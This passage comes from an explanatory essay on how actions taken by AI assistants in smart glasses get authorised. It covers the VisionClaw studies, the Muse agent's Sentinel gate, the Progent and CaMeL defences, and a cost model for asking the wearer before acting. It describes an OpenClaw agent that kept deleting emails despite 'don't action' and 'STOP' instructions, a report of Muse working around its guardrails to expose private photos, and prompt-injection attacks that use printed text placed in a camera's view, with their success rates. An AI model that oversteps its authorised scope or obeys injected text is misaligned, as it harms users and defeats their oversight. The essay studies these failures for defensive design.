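# Authorising actions taken by AI assistants in smart glasses and other wearables: user confirmation, organisational policy and audit trails

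## How a wearable assistant turns what it sees and hears into an external action

A wearable assistant is an AI system that senses and responds through a device worn on the body, usually with a phone or a cloud service doing the computing. Smart glasses are the most familiar such device, but earbuds and watches are also used. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first attempts at smart glasses, by Google and Vuzix, to 2010–2015. Specialised camera, display and audio glasses followed, and from 2023 makers connected them to models that process images and speech together. These models mostly gave answers. More recently, assistants have begun to take external actions, which change something outside the assistant, such as sending a message, making a payment or altering a record.

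After a wrong answer, the wearer may only need to ask again, but Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) point out in *From Seeing to Acting* that an unauthorised purchase can go on affecting the wearer and other people long after the glimpse that triggered it. A person or a piece of software therefore has to decide whether an action may go ahead. This decision is awkward on a wearable because the device that starts the action has little room to show what is about to happen.

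Zhang and colleagues describe smart glasses as a loop. Without its time indices, one turn of the loop is

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

Here o is the recent stream of observations, s is what the system holds in memory, q is the wearer's intent, and B is the budget of battery, heat, weight and network. F returns feedback y, an updated memory s′ and, optionally, an action α. Authorisation concerns α, and two of the inputs matter for it. The wearer may have stated the intent q, or the system may have inferred it. The device's permissions are part of o, alongside the camera frames, so the formula has no separate permission check between F and α.

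Several parties are involved in any such action. The wearer may own neither the device nor the accounts it uses. Bystanders are people nearby whom the device may see or hear, usually without their agreement. A phone relays the data to a model, which interprets it and generally runs on a cloud service. The tool provider is the shop or mail service whose software performs the operation, and it can refuse to do so. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse from browsing its store, according to CNN's *Meta is betting big on its Muse AI agent*. At work, the employer is also involved. It has rules about the glasses, the accounts and the records, and may own them.

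### One request through VisionClaw

VisionClaw is an open-source research system that connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Gemini Live, Google's service for real-time spoken conversation with a model, and OpenClaw, an agent program that operates a browser, files and accounts on a computer. The paper *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture in enough detail to follow a request from end to end. In its example, a wearer holds up a product and asks the assistant to check its price and reviews and, "if they look good", to add it to an Amazon cart. The request is already ambiguous, because the wearer has not said what counts as good.

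The glasses send sound and video to an app on the wearer's phone. The camera delivers 24 frames a second, and the app keeps about one of them, compressed to JPEG at half quality to save bandwidth and fees. This can introduce the first errors, because small print may become unreadable and the system has to work out what "this" refers to from whatever the remaining frame shows. One participant asked about a printed paper without noticing that it had moved out of view, and the system found the right paper in earlier footage. But the same reliance on older frames could lead the system to apply a request to something the wearer has just put back on the shelf. The microphone also picks up anyone speaking close by, and Liu and colleagues describe no step that checks whose voice gave the order.

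Gemini then either answers aloud or produces a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out an operation. VisionClaw gives it one tool, named "execute", with a single field for a task in ordinary English. Gemini has to fit the product in the user's hand, the condition about reviews and the destination into that field, and it can omit a size or a condition. Software inspecting the request would find no separate fields for seller, price or quantity. It also could not sort requests by type, because Gemini is instructed to use the same tool for everything from a web search to deleting a calendar entry.

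The phone app intercepts the call and forwards it to OpenClaw, which runs on a Mac or a rented server. The app also tracks unfinished tasks and handles timeouts. If the connection drops at this point, the silence does not show whether the item went into the cart, and a wearer who repeats the request may end up with two. (Duplicates do happen. The agent flagged one in a cart during the field study, whatever its cause.)

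OpenClaw opens Amazon in a browser, searches for the product, picks a match and adds it to the cart. Each step can go wrong, for example if OpenClaw picks a product with similar packaging or a different pack size. The result goes back through the phone to Gemini, which turns it into speech. Liu and colleagues call this spoken confirmation, but in authorisation, a confirmation is a person's approval of one specific proposed action, given just before the action runs. The wearer here hears a report after the action, based on OpenClaw's account of its own work, and any error in that account carries over into the report. A mistake matters less in this example because adding an item to a cart doesn't commit anyone to pay.

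### Authentication, authorisation and prompt injection

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. In VisionClaw, the phone app sends OpenClaw a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever presents it. The token is evidence that the request came from software that has it, but it doesn't identify the person who spoke.

Authorisation is the decision whether that party may carry out this particular action. A bank clerk may be sure that the caller is the account holder's son and still refuse him the money. The distinction is especially important with OpenClaw, because an authenticated request reaches a program that can do much more than the request requires. Gizmodo's *Please Don’t Hack Your Ray-Ban Smart Glasses to Buy Things for You* covered a demonstration in which Liu's glasses put a can of energy drink into an Amazon cart, and advised readers against copying it.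 It warned that OpenClaw can reach passwords, browser history, cookies and every file on the machine.

Prompt injection is text or other input from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. A model receives the wearer's words, the camera picture and the contents of web pages together, with nothing that reliably marks which words are instructions. A concert poster could include, under the dates, a line telling AI assistants to forward the reader's latest email to some address. A model making a calendar entry from the poster might comply, and authentication would not prevent this, because the request would come from the wearer's own app. Liu and colleagues report no test of such an attack, but their wearers did make calendar entries from posters and the agent did read mail and web pages, so injected text could have reached the model by any of these routes.

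### What the two VisionClaw studies found

In the laboratory study, 12 people each did four tasks in three conditions: with VisionClaw, with OpenClaw on a phone without camera input, and with glasses that could see and talk but not act, so participants finished the tasks by hand. The researchers balanced the order of conditions and used different receipts, papers and books each time. Only one participant had used AI glasses before. The table gives the mean time and the share of participants who succeeded.

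| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note of a receipt | 102 s, 58% | 128 s, 100% | 149 s, 100% |
| Draft an email to a paper's author | 106 s, 83% | 131 s, 67% | 216 s, 100% |
| Look up a book, add it to a cart if rated above 4.5 | 93 s, 100% | 101 s, 92% | 89 s, 92% |
| Control a smart light | 41 s, 100% | 32 s, 100% | 86 s, 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that VisionClaw was 13–37% faster. These figures match the averages across the four tasks: 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses without an agent. The 13% figure is weak evidence of a benefit, because VisionClaw was not significantly faster than the phone agent on any single task and was slower on average on the light task. It was significantly faster than the glasses without an agent on the email and light tasks. Most of the gain seems to come from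 having an agent, and rather little from wearing it.

Overall task success was 85.4% with VisionClaw, 89.6% with the phone agent and 97.9% by hand, differences too small to be significant with 12 participants. In the receipt task, five of the twelve notes failed with VisionClaw and none with the phone agent, where participants supplied the details themselves. That difference was not significant either, but Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures to the camera's difficulty with small or awkwardly placed print. An approval step can easily miss this kind of error. The participant wanted to save the note, so would have said yes to "Shall I save this receipt?" even though the contents were wrong.

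Every action in the study was also easy to undo, because the email stayed a draft and the book stayed in the cart. Even so, one participant said that "you will always have to double check".

For the second study, four of the authors wore the system in their daily lives from February through March 2026. They tested it themselves because VisionClaw needs deep access to a person's mail, calendar and files, and because constant recording raises privacy problems that they preferred to keep within the team. Over an average of 13.8 active days each, they logged 555 spoken interactions in 25.8 hours. Retrieving information made up 30% of these, shopping 19%, saving notes and documents 16%, communication 14%, recalling past events 12%, and controlling devices or automating chores 9%.

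Each command triggered 3.2 tool executions on average, most often shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or browser operations. In 29% of interactions there were four or more, and in one there were 27. The wearer in that case spoke a sentence and can hardly have had 27 separate operations in mind, so it is unclear what they authorised. The median wait from command to response was 12.2 seconds.

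Liu and colleagues offer only weak evidence that their system is useful, because four authors tested their own invention. They acknowledge that their technical knowledge affected how they used it and how much failure they tolerated. Since this bias favours the system, their reservations are more informative than their praise. They were happy to delegate small jobs, but still wanted to check purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. They also had trouble telling whether a task was still running or had silently failed, and one of them compared giving a command to a "lottery".

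VisionClaw acts only when the wearer speaks, but other designs offer help unasked. One is Alpha-Service, a glasses assistant presented in *AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which watches the video stream and can, for instance, give advice during a game of blackjack. Its only external tool is web search, so if it misjudges what the wearer wants, the result is little worse than an unwanted remark. Liu and colleagues name proactive help as the next step for VisionClaw. A system that combined proactive help with VisionClaw's ability to act would lose the evidence VisionClaw normally has that somebody asked for the action.

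### What differs from a phone

Much of what researchers know about approving an agent's actions comes from phones and computers, but six of the twelve recent smart-glasses models that Yuan and colleagues tabulate have no display. A phone can show a recipient, an amount and the full text of a message at a glance, and the user can look again. Glasses without a display have to read all of this aloud, and the wearer has to remember it.

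The listener is often busy as well. VisionClaw's wearers gave orders while brushing their teeth, walking, exercising and cooking. They found the wait calmer than staring at a loading indicator, but it also meant that nobody was watching the action run.

People nearby can hear the wearer's spoken commands and approvals, and the microphone also picks up their voices. Liu and colleagues found that having to speak each request aloud hinders use in public and around other people. Requiring more spoken approvals makes this worse and gives wearers a reason to avoid a step that protects them.

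The processors in current glasses cannot run the largest models, and Yuan and colleagues regard cloud computing as indispensable. Every request therefore depends on a chain of network connections, any of which may fail while the wearer is in a lift or on a train. This is partly why VisionClaw has an audio-only mode. Delay matters even when the connections hold. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about fifteen metres in 12 seconds, so the shelf, door or colleague in question may be behind them by the time the answer comes. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that evidence can go stale and feedback can arrive too late to be useful.

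The camera may be the largest difference between smart glasses and a phone agent. A phone user usually chooses what to photograph or paste, but glasses that stream video capture whatever the wearer faces, which may include a stranger's poster or a letter on a colleague's desk. Liu and colleagues observe that bystanders' worry shifts from being recorded to having someone's AI identify them and look them up.

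### What products could do by December 2026

The consumer product most similar to VisionClaw is Muse, an agent that Meta announced on 8 September. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Muse Spark, by contrast, is a model, and glasses that have it do not necessarily have Muse. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list Muse Spark as an improvement to the assistant on its glasses from the week of 29 June.

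Meta's Muse agent can send emails, make phone calls, book travel and buy things. It asks for permission before sensitive actions such as purchases (Engadget, *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, 2026), and a separate agent called Sentinel helps to keep it from doing anything the user has not approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). In *The Biggest News From Connect 2026* (2026), a summary of its September conference, Meta promised that Muse would come to its AI glasses "in the coming months" and be able to act on what the wearer is looking at. One of Meta's examples is a flier on a wall, where an attacker could also put an injected instruction. At the same event, Meta announced connections to Walmart and other shops, with payment through Shop Pay and PayPal.

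It is unclear whether Muse has since reached the glasses. Kumari's *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches*, published on 12 November, reported that the agent was arriving on watches, with voice, text and dictation as input, and still described the glasses as a plan. Engadget's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, from the same autumn, found that the feature had not officially rolled out, though a Meta support page listed it as in "beta". Meta's December announcement of a $299 pocket device, *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), mentions AI glasses in passing but reports no launch on them. It seems that by December an agent able to spend its user's money had reached watches and a pocket device, and was in beta at most on Meta's glasses.

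Meta's devices differ in what they capture and when. The Charm's cameras capture an image only when the user asks for a photo or taps the screen, and the device unlocks with a fingerprint, which is a stronger identity check than a voice heard in the street. The new Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses have no camera, partly because of privacy concerns (Shivam, 2026, *Beyond phones*). They therefore cannot pass the contents of a poster to a model, but they can still pass on a web page or an overheard voice.

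## Separating the proposal of an action from permission to carry it out

Suppose a wearer stops at a concert poster and asks the assistant to put the date in the calendar. The assistant's model can also write emails and fill in order forms, and the assistant may have access to the wearer's email if the wearer has connected an account and allowed it to read and send messages. But the wearer intends, and has authorised, only one calendar entry.

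In a simple request, the wearer's intention and authorisation coincide. In other cases, a wearer may want something they have no authority to approve, such as a change to an employer's record, or may approve a payment they did not intend because they misheard the amount. The software that receives the request often checks only for access. A mail service will send a message if it receives a valid credential for an account with sending rights, whatever the wearer intended.

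Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its own access. The term comes from Norm Hardy's article. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to the system's directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could tell it where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the file that held the billing records. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

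The compiler acted for both the operator and the customer, and the operating system had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using to open the file. Nobody had stolen a password, and the compiler had worked as its programmers intended. An assistant is in the same position if the concert poster carries an injected instruction to forward the wearer's mail. The assistant can send mail from the wearer's account even though the poster's author cannot, so neither authentication nor a check of the assistant's access rights would catch this.

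The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task needs. An assistant that can only write to the calendar cannot forward mail. But this requires somebody to know the task in advance, and a general assistant is useful largely because the wearer can ask it for anything. Microsoft runs an agent that maintains cloud systems and restricts what the agent can access. After a year in production, it concluded that restricting access was only part of the solution, because the authority that makes the agent useful also makes it risky.

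Zhang and colleagues use a scale for smart glasses that runs from L0 to L5: capture, reactive perception, contextual assistance, persistent state, governed action and embodied coupling. L5 extends to robots and other bodies, so governed action (L4) is the highest level that concerns the wearer's own assistant. They treat a level as a claim about a particular task, which needs evidence and depends partly on the system's authority to act. They also distinguish the prerequisites for a level from a demonstrated capability. On that distinction, glasses that can place an order have a prerequisite for L4, but their maker still has to show that the ordering is governed.

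### The argument for a gate outside the model

An authorisation gate is a component outside the model that allows a tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. Permission needs this separate check because the model's input includes surroundings that the wearer does not control, and that input can change what the model proposes. If the same model, working from the same context, also decides whether the proposal is permissible, the input that changed the proposal can change the decision too.

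The model clearly reads untrusted surroundings, even when the camera works only on request. A wearer who asks about a flier wants the assistant to read it, and the text it must read for the task might also carry an attack.

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text changes a model's output. The study assumed an attacker who can only place text where the camera will see it, and who knows the kind of place, such as a stairway or an exit, but not what the wearer will ask. A language model wrote candidate lines of up to 15 words for each kind of scene, and the researchers tried these on digital images before printing any. They then put the printed text up in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses.

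Twelve models answered questions about the scenes. Three of the six kinds of attack were meant to disrupt a task or decision by making the model refuse to describe the scene, give the wrong direction to an exit or overlook a hazard such as stairs. The other three were meant to produce offensive language, disparaging descriptions of people and slanted accounts of events. GPT-5.2 judged whether each attack had worked. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on four of the models, before and after the researchers added a filter.

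| Model | Refuses to describe the scene | Wrong exit direction | Overlooks a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet | 31% → 12% | 0% | 62% → 23% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. Nearly all the rates in the full results are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on about 26 photographs. The abstract gives a real-world success rate of "up to" 60%, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 100% unless it is an average over tasks or conditions. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, were well behind the best available by 2026.

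Still, the results suggest that better models alone won't solve the problem, because some of the largest models were the most susceptible. Distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. Attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B succeeded 67% of the time at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres. Some of the attack text was in a language the wearer might not read, or was hard for a person to see. A wearer who hasn't noticed the text has no particular reason to doubt a proposal based on it.

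The study tested the model's answers, not external actions such as sending or buying something. A wrong answer can still endanger the wearer, as when the model overlooks the stairs. Proposed actions are probably vulnerable too, because the same model produces them from the same picture, but how often an attack on glasses would lead to a harmful tool call remains an open question.

The filter in the table, TaCo-Guard, finds the text in an image and has a separate language model score each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. It blurs anything that scores above 0.7 before the main model sees the image. This usually helped a great deal, but for one model, the success rate of attacks that slant the account of an event only fell from 19% to 15%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model may be unstable and that blurring can remove useful text. Real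 signs are difficult to handle because some, such as "Do not enter", are instructions the wearer needs.

Their second defence compares the model's internal representation of the original image with that of the blurred one, and pulls the parts that differ unusually back towards the blurred version. In a preliminary test on two small models, wrong-direction attacks fell from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 and from 4% to zero on the other model, though the latter may be a difference of one photograph. Both defences make bad proposals rarer, but neither decides whether a proposal may go ahead.

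### When the rule exists only in the conversation

The last premise is that a check made by the same model in the same context can fail along with the proposal. The best-known case in its favour involved no attacker at all. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had OpenClaw working on her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) quotes, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while it carried on, and in the end she ran to the computer and killed the program. The agent's own account, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces, was that it had trashed and archived hundreds of messages. (Axios later described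 the losses as files on her Mac, but Yue's posts are about email.)

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses its working memory to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says this memory has to hold everything the agent handles, not just the chat, so a large inbox can crowd out the rule about what to do with it. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Short test sessions may similarly miss this problem in a wearable assistant that people use all day.

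The explanation is uncertain, though. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply does not establish that the instruction had survived, because her question restated the rule and a model could easily produce such an apology from the question alone. She also told another user that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she says that she may have missed something and has not figured that part out.

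Whether the agent forgot the rule or disregarded it hardly matters for the design of a gate. The rule was a sentence in the model's inputs, and the mail account accepted deletions throughout. If software outside the model had held every deletion until Yue approved it, the messages would have stayed where they were in either case. The agent tried to fix the problem by writing the rule into a memory file, which protects the rule from compaction but still relies on the model to follow it.

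A news report offers weaker evidence for the same point. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a second-hand account, not a published test, so it cannot show whether a gate would have contained the model, but it makes it harder to assume that more capable models will keep to their limits unaided.

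These cases support a separate check, but they don't show what kind it should be. The premise is about the same model working from the same context. A second model that sees only the proposed action and the wearer's original request might well notice what the first one missed.

### Sentinel and the credential store in Muse

Meta's Muse agent is the most prominent consumer product with a gate of this kind. It has reached Meta's smart glasses in beta (*AI at the press of a button*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 3 December). *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the design from inside the company. Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but still expects it to make mistakes, so it built the rest of the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack.

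Meta divides each user's virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, into two zones. One is a closed compartment that holds the agent, its working files and the tools it runs. Even full administrator rights inside the compartment do not extend to the rest of the machine. Security services run in the other zone, because the compartment has to process untrusted data. One of these services uses its own models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, including for signs of prompt injection.

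According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can use a person's passwords and payment methods without seeing them. An injected instruction therefore cannot make the model reveal a stored password. The confused deputy problem remains, because an agent that can use a credential can misuse it without reading it. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) adds that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in connected email, which closes a route by which an agent with access to someone's inbox could get into their other accounts.

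Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it, and Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves. Sentinel decides by comparing both the action and the outgoing information with the permissions the user has granted. Checking the outgoing information matters because an agent can leak a private email without sending any mail, for instance by putting the email's contents into a web search.

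If all this works as Meta describes, the instruction on the concert poster should only lead to a proposed action. Sentinel blocks the forwarding if the user has let Muse read mail but not send it. A user who has allowed sending would normally get a request for approval, depending on their settings, and would have to notice that something was wrong.

Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, describes internal posts by Meta employees who were testing the agent. According to one post, someone asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it worked around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. The request was harmless, and although the agent was evidently able to reach the photos, nobody had authorised it to expose them. Meta did not comment. Vishal Shah, a vice president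 at the company, told Reuters that Meta had delayed the launch in April to make Muse more secure and that it had since met "the minimum bar".

The isolation of the virtual machines has also had problems. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports, based on internal posts and an anonymous source at Meta, that engineers found several flaws shortly before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive company databases. Repairs began on 27 August, and Muse came out on 8 September. The source spoke of "half-baked protections being rushed out", while Meta told Koebler that it was proud of its work on safety. Koebler also notes that such a security push is not necessarily unusual before a major launch.

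After the launch, an outside researcher reported another flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. Meta then added a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.

These reports describe ways around Sentinel, not cases where it approved an action it should have blocked. A permission check only helps if every action has to pass through it. An agent that escapes from its virtual machine, or an attacker who gets in from outside, may be able to act without Sentinel's approval. Meta seems to take this possibility seriously, since it pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a way to escape.

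### Fixed rules and model-based checks

A gate can apply fixed rules, use a model to judge each action, or combine the two. Muse probably combines them. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a model makes some of the decisions, and the requirement that the user approve every purchase is a fixed rule.

*Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) checks each tool call against a policy of fixed rules that list the permitted tools and limit the values the agent may pass to them. A rule could, for example, let an assistant send mail only to people in the wearer's contacts. Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, and they report that the agents stayed useful. Someone has to write the policies, though. Progent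 can have a language model do this from the user's request, but the protection then depends on how well that model understood the request.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that restricts the agent further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted emails or web pages, but it cannot call tools and can only return values such as a date or an address. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call. An injected instruction can still make the second model return a false date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the wearer's mail. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

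Progent's main figure measures successful attacks and CaMeL's measures completed tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the two systems. They suggest that strong protection need not make an agent useless. But AgentDojo's agents work with text on a computer, and it isn't clear how much of the result would carry over to a device that takes in pictures and speech.

CaMeL will probably be harder to apply to wearables, because it depends on separating the user's request, which it treats as trusted, from data, which it doesn't. If a wearer says "email the organiser on this poster", the program CaMeL writes can be safe, but the address still comes from the poster. CaMeL can track where the address came from, and a rule can then require the wearer's approval. But wearers often refer to things they can see, so a rule that required approval for every value from the camera would interrupt them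 very frequently. The request is also less trustworthy on a wearable. If the microphone picks up a bystander's sentence and the system takes it for the wearer's, CaMeL will write a program to carry out the bystander's request.

Progent also needs tool calls with separate fields, which a wearable may not provide. VisionClaw's tool has a single free-text field, so Progent's rules would have almost nothing to compare. A designer who wants a rule-based gate has to split such a tool into many narrower ones, with separate fields for the recipient, the seller and the amount.

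A model-based check handles loosely worded requests better than a fixed rule does. It can detect that forwarding a mailbox is unrelated to a concert date, whereas a rule that permits sending mail would let the message through. However, it may be open to the same manipulation as the assistant, especially if it processes the same poster. That isn't a decisive reason to avoid it, because human approval is also fallible. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, and it has since automated some of the approvals.

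It seems best to use both fixed rules and a model, but to give the model less power. Fixed rules suit limits that should always hold, such as no payment without approval. The model can check the actions that the rules allow and block them or refer them to the wearer, but it should not be able to lift a fixed limit. That way, an attacker who fools the model can do only what the rules already allow.

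### The objection that a gate cannot know intent

A gate can check a proposed action and perhaps the request that led to it, but not what the wearer meant. If a wearer asks for a packet of coffee and the assistant chooses the wrong size, the gate will still approve the order as long as the seller, price and account are within the rules. It can also block an email to a stranger whom the wearer wants to contact. One could therefore argue that a gate enforces the easy part of authorisation and omits the important part, which is checking that the action is what the wearer wanted.

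A gate seems useful even when it can't check what the wearer intended. A bank's daily transfer limit, for example, caps the loss from a theft or a mistake, whatever the customer's reason for paying. But this argument supports the gate only as a way to limit damage, and a cap would do little for a wearer whose assistant keeps ordering the wrong coffee.

A more ambitious approach is to turn the wearer's intention into limits before the model reads anything untrusted. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes credentials that cover a single task and expire no later than the task does. It also proposes a "Trust Ratchet", which removes some of the agent's powers when a specified event occurs and restores them only in a newly authorised task. On glasses, the event could be the camera picking up text the wearer had not asked about, after which the assistant could not send mail until the wearer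 made a new request. This is a vendor's reference architecture, not evidence from use. On a busy street, the camera might pick up such text every few seconds.

How well this works depends on how much the wearer has said. Yue's instruction was explicit, and a gate could have enforced it without understanding anything about her or her email. A request to buy something if the reviews "look good" leaves far more open to interpretation. The objection is strongest for proactive assistants, because there may be no request at all from which to derive limits.

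When neither rules nor a model can settle a case, the gate can prompt the wearer to decide. Microsoft still considers human review the right boundary for changes that cannot be undone. Only the wearer knows what they meant, but they can't compare that with the proposed action unless the device describes the action accurately.

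## Which actions should wait for the wearer's approval

Each approval request takes some of the wearer's attention, and people who face many requests tend to stop reading them. A designer therefore has to choose which actions should require approval. It makes more sense to base that choice on the consequences of a wrong action than on the tool involved, because an assistant can use the same mail service to tell a friend that the wearer is running late or to send a stranger the wearer's bank statement.

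### Five properties that matter

An action's reversibility depends on whether someone can restore the earlier state, how long they have to do it, and how much effort or money it takes. A deleted email might be recoverable from the bin for a month, but only if the wearer notices in that time that it is gone.

The size of the loss is whatever the wearer cannot recover after using every remedy. Buying a £900 laptop with free returns can therefore put less money at risk than buying a non-refundable £30 ticket.

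Effects on other people need separate attention, because those people haven't agreed to anything and usually can't see the request.

Disclosing information is hard to reverse because nobody can make a stranger forget an address. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto makes a similar point about AI agents in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), saying that a user can withdraw access later but there is "no taking back" the data an agent has already seen.

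Lastly, the device may have misread or misheard something. This is a bigger problem on a wearable than on a phone, where the user often types the name or the amount. Misreading or mishearing makes a wrong action more likely but doesn't change how much harm that action does.

The table sorts ten actions by these properties, starting with those that least need the wearer's approval. The entries are judgements about a typical case, not measurements. "Act" means the assistant goes ahead and reports what it did, "weigh" means whether it should ask depends on the numbers, and "ask" means it should ask every time.

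| Action | Can the wearer undo it? | Loss if wrong | Other people affected | Information disclosed | What the device may mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a concert to the calendar | Yes | A missed concert | None | None | The date | Act |
| Save a note of a receipt | Yes, while the receipt exists | A wrong expense claim | Rarely any | None | Small print | Act |
| Put a book in an online cart | Yes | None before payment | None | An interest in the book | The edition | Act |
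| Switch off a light at home | Yes | Usually none | Anyone in the room | None | Which light | Act |
| Move old emails to the bin | Yes, until the bin empties | A lost message | Rarely any | None | Which emails | Weigh |
| Order a £5 packet of coffee | Partly | Up to £5 | None | An address, to the shop | The size | Weigh |
| Tell a friend "I'm running late" | No | Usually small | The friend | The wearer's plans | Which friend | Weigh |
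| Change a stock record at work | Yes, if the old figure survives | A wrong delivery | Colleagues | None | The label or quantity | Ask |
| Give a buyer the home address | No | Possibly severe | The household | The address | Who is asking | Ask |
| Unlock the front door for a visitor | Not once someone is inside | Possibly severe | The household | None | Who is at the door | Ask |

Circumstances can move an action up or down the table. Switching off a light is harmless in an empty kitchen, but not on a staircase while somebody is walking down it.

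Some products also prohibit certain actions even if the user approves them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes the rules for Duet, an agent that works in a user's connected accounts through a cloud computer. Even with approval, Duet may not enter someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts. It needs approval each time it makes a payment or creates an account. It must never share passwords or full card numbers. It needs explicit consent to share other private information, such as health details, but an instruction to send that information can count as consent.

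Users often approve actions without reading them. A ban on moving their own money still works in those cases, though it may seem heavy-handed.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule covers the middle of the table. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss that nobody can recover, d the chance that the wearer catches the error when asked, and c the cost of the interruption, expressed in money. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the wearer stops a share d of the errors, which leaves (1 − d) × p × L, but pays c whether or not anything was wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

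d × p × L > c

For the packet of coffee, suppose the chance of an error is p = 0.10, the loss from an error is L = £5 and the cost of asking is c = £0.20. These numbers are invented but plausible. If the wearer would catch eight errors in ten (d = 0.8), the question is worth £0.40, which is more than it costs, so the assistant should ask. If the wearer would catch only three in ten (d = 0.3), the question is worth £0.15, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is d = 0.4.

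In this second case, where d = 0.3, ordering without a question costs the wearer an expected £0.50, and ordering with one costs £0.55. Both costs are high for a £5 purchase, so the order is not safe either way, and the designer should look for a way to lower them. One option is to ask a better question. "Shall I order the coffee?" gives the wearer no details to check, but including the size and price might raise d to 0.6, which would make the question worth £0.30.

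The other option is to reduce the possible loss. If the shop accepts cancellations and a mistake costs only £1, the expected loss from ordering without asking falls to £0.10. Even if the wearer caught every error, asking would save only £0.10, which is less than the £0.20 cost of the interruption, so the assistant should place the order without asking. Where this option is available, it is usually better because it doesn't rely on the wearer paying attention.

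How disruptive an interruption is also changes from minute to minute. A question that barely disturbs someone on a sofa could be dangerous on a busy road. In their formal model of smart glasses, Zhang and colleagues set a limit on social disruption that the system must stay below, rather than trading disruption against benefits. On that view, the assistant sometimes shouldn't ask at all, and an action that needs approval has to wait.

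The rule fails under attack because p is no longer fixed. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt to steal £2,000. With d = 0.8, asking is worth £0.16, below the £0.20 threshold, so the assistant would carry out these requests without asking. Once attackers learned this, they would send many more of them and choose moments when the wearer was least likely to notice. Payments therefore need a fixed rule even when the average loss is small, and it is reasonable to apply it to the coffee order too.

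The rule also fails when somebody else bears the loss. A wearer who sends a colleague's medical details to the wrong person may lose nothing, so L would be near zero if it counted only the wearer's own losses. Adding the colleague's loss to L makes the calculation more accurate, but the wearer still has no authority to accept that loss on the colleague's behalf and may have no reason to look for the error. In such cases, blocking the action or requiring the affected person's agreement is more appropriate than asking the wearer.

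### How often people catch a dangerous request

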